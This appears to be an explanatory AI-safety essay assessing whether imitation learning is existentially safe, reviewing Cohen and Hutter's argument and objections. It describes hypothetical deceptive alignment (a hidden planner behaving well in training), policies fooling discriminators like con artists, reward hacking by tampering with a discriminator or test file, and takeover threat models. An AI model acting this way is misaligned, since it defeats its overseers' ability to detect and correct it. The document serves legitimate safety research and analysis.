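A policy that copied the driver's recordings might have learned to slow down for blue billboards instead of schools, which would endanger a few pedestrians on a new road. AI safety researchers have argued about whether the same problem could lead a very capable system that passes for human in training to do something catastrophic afterwards.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an AI trained to imitate humans probably wouldn't cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they had such control. An AI that did both would be easy to distinguish from a person, but an advanced imitator should imitate well. So anyone who predicts extinction has to explain carefully how training towards indistinguishability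 could go so wrong.

The claim about extinction is stronger than the claim about control, so the argument gives less reason to rule out an AI that seizes power and keeps people alive. Nobody has ever been able to control all of humanity, so history is poor evidence of what people would do if they could. But even a tyrant usually wants subjects, and someone who accepted human extinction would have to accept the death of their own family.

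Cohen and Hutter defend only supervised learning on human actions, and they answer six arguments that a model trained this way could still cause extinction.

### Wrong explanations of human behaviour

A model may fit human data while learning the wrong explanation for it. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries about this in the case of planning. People plan, so a model that predicts their decisions well should contain something like planning, though probably not exactly the human kind. For instance, people may only plan a certain distance ahead, but a model might learn to plan without that limit because that rule is simpler. The model would mostly make the same everyday decisions as a person, but on a large task, unlimited planning might favour seizing every resource that could help.

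Cohen and Hutter reply that the data rule this out. No one in the data has taken over the world to be sure of finishing a task, so a model of people as optimal planners would predict them badly. A model could represent people as optimal planners in a few contexts and as ordinary humans everywhere else, but it would be more complicated than one that represents them as human throughout.

Krueger called a similar reply "a very good argument" in an online discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?*, but wasn't sure it was decisive. He thinks neural networks learn partly through sudden insights, so a network might discover planning before it learns the restrictions that make planning human. The network would be dangerous until it learned those restrictions. But nobody carries out a model's predictions during supervised training, so this matters only if training stops too early.

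Christiano's argument concerns an idealised predictor, which considers every program that could have produced its data and favours shorter ones. Mark Xu explains the idea in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A short program can describe a whole universe, and some of these universes would contain intelligent beings. These beings might try to influence our world by making their universe output the same data we gave the predictor, followed by a false prediction at a crucial moment.

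Cohen and Hutter argue that the beings would have to choose at random which world's data to copy, from all the worlds that are important and easy to exploit. A program that made the same random choice without simulating any beings would be shorter, so the predictor should prefer it. In the comments on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano answers that picking out one particular camera on Earth takes a long description, whereas a civilisation could put its message in many places where a short program would find it. Cohen objects that the beings can't know how anyone reads data out of their universe. In his example, the reading rule has 80 parts with three equally likely settings each, which gives about 10³⁸ combinations, and intelligence doesn't help the beings guess the right one.

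*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* also objects that the ideal predictor is uncomputable, so the beings couldn't strictly simulate anybody who used it. A real neural network doesn't search through all programs, so we can learn little from this dispute about the systems people actually build.

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Branwen, 2022) is a story about a model that reads about a fictional rogue AI, finds that the description fits its own situation, and starts to act like that AI. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a model that imitates the author would write a story, not a working plan. This is a good reply for a model that imitates one author, but a model trained on a whole literature can draw on more knowledge than any single writer has, as in the example of the lawyer and the doctor, so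 its plans might be better than any author's.

Branwen's fictional system learns from rewards as well as by imitation, and it acts like the rogue AI because it predicts an enormous reward for doing so. The story is therefore a better warning about systems that combine imitation with reinforcement learning, as current language models do, than about pure imitators.

### A planner inside the predictor

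A predictor might also contain a part that pursues a goal. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. Cohen and Hutter consider the same argument for imitators. A part of the model that directs its attention would aim at accurate predictions, and it might conclude that controlling the world's resources would improve them.

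They reply that this part would need beliefs about the effects of its choices. The simplest belief is that its choices affect a computation that ends when the model makes its prediction. A more complicated one is that its choices also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both beliefs fit everything in training, because the choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation. The part therefore has no reason to adopt the more complicated belief.

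Cohen and Hutter argue that choosing an action requires knowledge of what would happen if the computer did something else, which a description of the actual world doesn't include. In their view, a good predictor of people could lack this knowledge even if it had learned a great deal about Earth and its computers. The extra knowledge may be small compared with the rest of what a large language model learns, so their argument depends mainly on the fact that supervised training never makes that knowledge useful.

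Yudkowsky made the related point on Twitter in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself be able to do that kind of reasoning. Cohen and Hutter don't dispute this, but they distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. To predict an engineer's emails, a model may have to work out how she would order computer parts. This plan is only a step towards predicting her next word, and no part of the model has a reason to carry it out. The model also needs to plan as she does, somewhat lazily, because better planning would make its predictions worse. If someone connected the model to an email account, it would send roughly the emails she would have sent.

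The last of the six arguments adapts a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training so that training won't change its real goal. In the version for imitators, the model contains a planner with an unrelated goal. During training, the planner uses another part of the network to work out what a person would do, and outputs the answer. After training, it pursues its own goal.

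Cohen and Hutter first reply that the planner would have to believe that its world continues after the next training update, and supervised learning gives it no reason to. They also argue that training would gradually remove the planner. During training, the planner only approves the imitation, and a component that always approved would do just as well. Training keeps adjusting the network to improve its predictions, and the planner can't protect itself from these adjustments while it can only approve. Similarly, a network that had learned to recognise both pictures and sounds would gradually lose its ability to recognise sounds if it were then trained only on pictures.

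They admit this isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on the design of the network. A planner that hardly affects the output may also change slowly, so it could still be there when training ends.

### What a test can establish

Cohen and Hutter assume that the imitator imitates well, so it matters how anyone would know. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) connects this question with the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The paper calls a machine behaviourally aligned if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from a human's.

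A LessWrong essay, *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, takes this idea to an extreme with a strong form of the test, in which every person has a machine copy that no detector can tell from the original, even with 10³⁰ computing operations. Suppose these copies replaced everyone with any influence over the world, one person at a time. If a replacement changed the course of events, that change would reveal the copy, which would then have failed the test. The essay concludes that a world run by copies would turn out as well as one run by people.

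This proof works only if the copies are almost perfect, because tiny differences can add up. If each replacement shifts the probabilities of future events by at most one in a million, replacing 100 officials shifts them by at most one in 10,000. After a million replacements, the bound no longer rules out any outcome.

Commenters on *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* raised a more basic objection, that an AI could pass the test and misbehave later. One of them defined a test as "something you do before it matters". A bank may hire an applicant who passes an honesty test and then steals its money. If many applicants are con artists who can act, the test is nearly useless. The author replied that the strong Turing test is a mathematical standard, and that a copy that misbehaves later never met it. Another commenter objected that this reduces the argument to saying that an aligned AI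 is aligned.

The standard makes sense as a definition, but training cannot establish that a system meets it, because a discriminator can only evaluate what the policy does in training. A very capable policy might act like a con artist, producing human-like behaviour by working out what the discriminator will classify as human. Its reasoning would then differ from that of the people in the data, yet its output could be identical throughout training.

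The author answered that training tends to find the simplest model that fits the data, which would leave out such elaborate schemes. Cohen and Hutter rely on simplicity in a similar way. This is a reasonable argument against hidden plots, but the driver's policy could go wrong without any plot. A large blue rectangle is probably easier to recognise than a school, so a preference for simple rules might favour the wrong goal.

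A discriminator that could examine the policy's internal workings would be harder to fool. A commenter on Krueger's post suggested that it might notice the policy forming a harmful plan and recognise that the person would never make such a plan. Krueger replied that he didn't expect anyone to have such an ideal discriminator in time for the systems he was worried about.

### Small errors and unusual power

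No real copy of a person will be perfect, so its safety depends on how much harm small errors can do. *Just Imitate Humans?* asks whether many fast copies of people could stop others from building a dangerous AI. A commenter doubted that the copies would be ready in time. A copy needs an accurate model of human values to be safe, while a dangerous AI needs only a rough idea that people would oppose it.

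The author thought that moderate errors would be tolerable, because a copy with slightly wrong values would be like a slightly unusual person, while indifference to human life would be an extreme error. The author also expected copies to pursue their aims lazily and with common sense, as people tend to do.

This answer is less convincing for rare mistakes. Suppose a million copies each make 1,000 decisions a day, and one decision in a million is a disaster that the original person would have avoided. The copies would then cause 1,000 disasters a day. They would also share flaws, so a situation that confuses one copy could confuse all of them at once.

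Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain. They prove an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. The requests for help quickly become rarer. Like DAgger, the method that corrected the racing kart, their method requires the demonstrator to remain available.

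An accurate copy would still have human weaknesses, including the biases discussed earlier. Participants in the *Just Imitate Humans?* discussion wondered whether a copy might panic if it discovered it was a copy, or become ambitious if it managed other copies. The author didn't expect copies of well-adjusted people to kill everyone, even in strange circumstances. That may be right, but recordings of people doing office work contain little evidence of how those people would behave if they commanded a million copies of themselves.

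The Turing-test essay avoids part of this problem by replacing each person with one copy, which leaves the distribution of power unchanged. It argues that the result would at least be no worse than a world without AI. That argument would not apply to a company that ran a million copies of one person, even if every copy were perfect.

### When the reward comes from a judge

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they do consider dangerous. Adversarial imitation falls between the two, because it uses reinforcement learning to make a policy more human-like. Their defence of imitation depends on several features of supervised learning, and adversarial imitation shares only some of them.

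If the discriminator is perfect and always up to date, adversarial training has the same optimum as supervised copying, which is to match human behaviour exactly. A policy that caused human extinction would score very badly under either method. If the discriminator is frozen or limited, the highest-scoring behaviour may not be human at all. For example, the student model trained by Wiliński and colleagues wrote ever longer answers.

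Adversarial training could be safer in one respect. Supervised copying minimises the forward KL, which rises by only 0.01 if a model gives 1% of its probability to something no person would ever do. The reverse KL becomes infinite in the same case.

The discriminator can penalise a behaviour only if the policy produces it during training. A behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts. Supervised learning doesn't have this limitation, because raising the probability of the recorded human action lowers the combined probability of all the alternatives, including those the model has never tried.

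This difference also weakens the reply to Hubinger and colleagues. In supervised learning, the recordings supply the correct answer whatever the model does, but in reinforcement learning the policy's own behaviour determines what it gets rewarded for. A planner inside the policy could therefore influence its own training by avoiding certain actions. Cohen and Hutter argue that Hubinger and colleagues' examples don't apply to imitators because the examples come from reinforcement learning, but that argument doesn't work for adversarial imitation. A planner might also survive training because it helps to fool the discriminator, whereas in Cohen and Hutter's supervised case it does nothing useful.

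The reply about the planner's beliefs depends on what the policy can affect. A policy that writes a single bug fix affects only its own text and its score. A robot trained with GAIL also affects what it sees next, and its training credits each action with the scores that follow. It therefore benefits from learning how its actions change the outside world and from learning to look ahead, at least over the period the discount factor covers. In Cohen and Hutter's account, supervised imitation provides no incentive to learn either.

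Imitating people perfectly maximises reward only if the policy cannot tamper with the discriminator, and a policy that can affect the world might be able to. Suppose it could fix the discriminator's output, D, at 0.99 by first taking ten steps that no person would take, which therefore receive no reward under GAIL's formula. With a discount factor of 0.99, tampering would yield a total reward of about 416, compared with 69 for matching human behaviour exactly. The log-odds formula penalises the ten steps, but even if D were one in a million at each of them, tampering would yield about 280, compared with zero for an exact match.

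*Just Imitate Humans?* initially claimed that a policy in an adversarial scheme has an incentive to take over the world and shut off the discriminator. This claim was later withdrawn for existing generative adversarial networks, where the model receives only updates from the discriminator and has no reason to think that the discriminator's output depends on the state of the world. A language-model agent with access to the computers that run its own training would be more worrying. Even then, the agent would have to discover tampering during training or learn to pursue reward for its own sake, and a high possible reward guarantees neither.

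The closest experiment is Damani and colleagues' work with Countdown-Code, where adding a discriminator nearly eliminated the model's tampering with the test file, a separate judge of its work. The model had no way to interfere with the discriminator itself. The experiment also measured behaviour only on the kind of puzzle the model had trained on, so it doesn't show what goal the model would pursue elsewhere.

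Most developers keep a language model human-like with a KL penalty for diverging from a reference policy, rather than with a discriminator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty can fail even if the reference policy is an ideal predictor of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor is uncertain what the person would do, so it assigns some probability to actions the person would never take. If it assigns a harmful action a probability of one in 1,000, a policy that always takes that action incurs a KL penalty of only 6.9 times the weight β, which a large reward can outweigh. The paper suggests using a predictor that requests help when it is uncertain.

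A perfect discriminator, by contrast, would set D to zero in the same situation if the policy reached it during training and no person ever had, however reasonable the policy's actions were. This discourages the policy from seeking out unfamiliar situations. But if the situation first arises after training, the discriminator has never scored it, and the reward does not determine what the policy will do.
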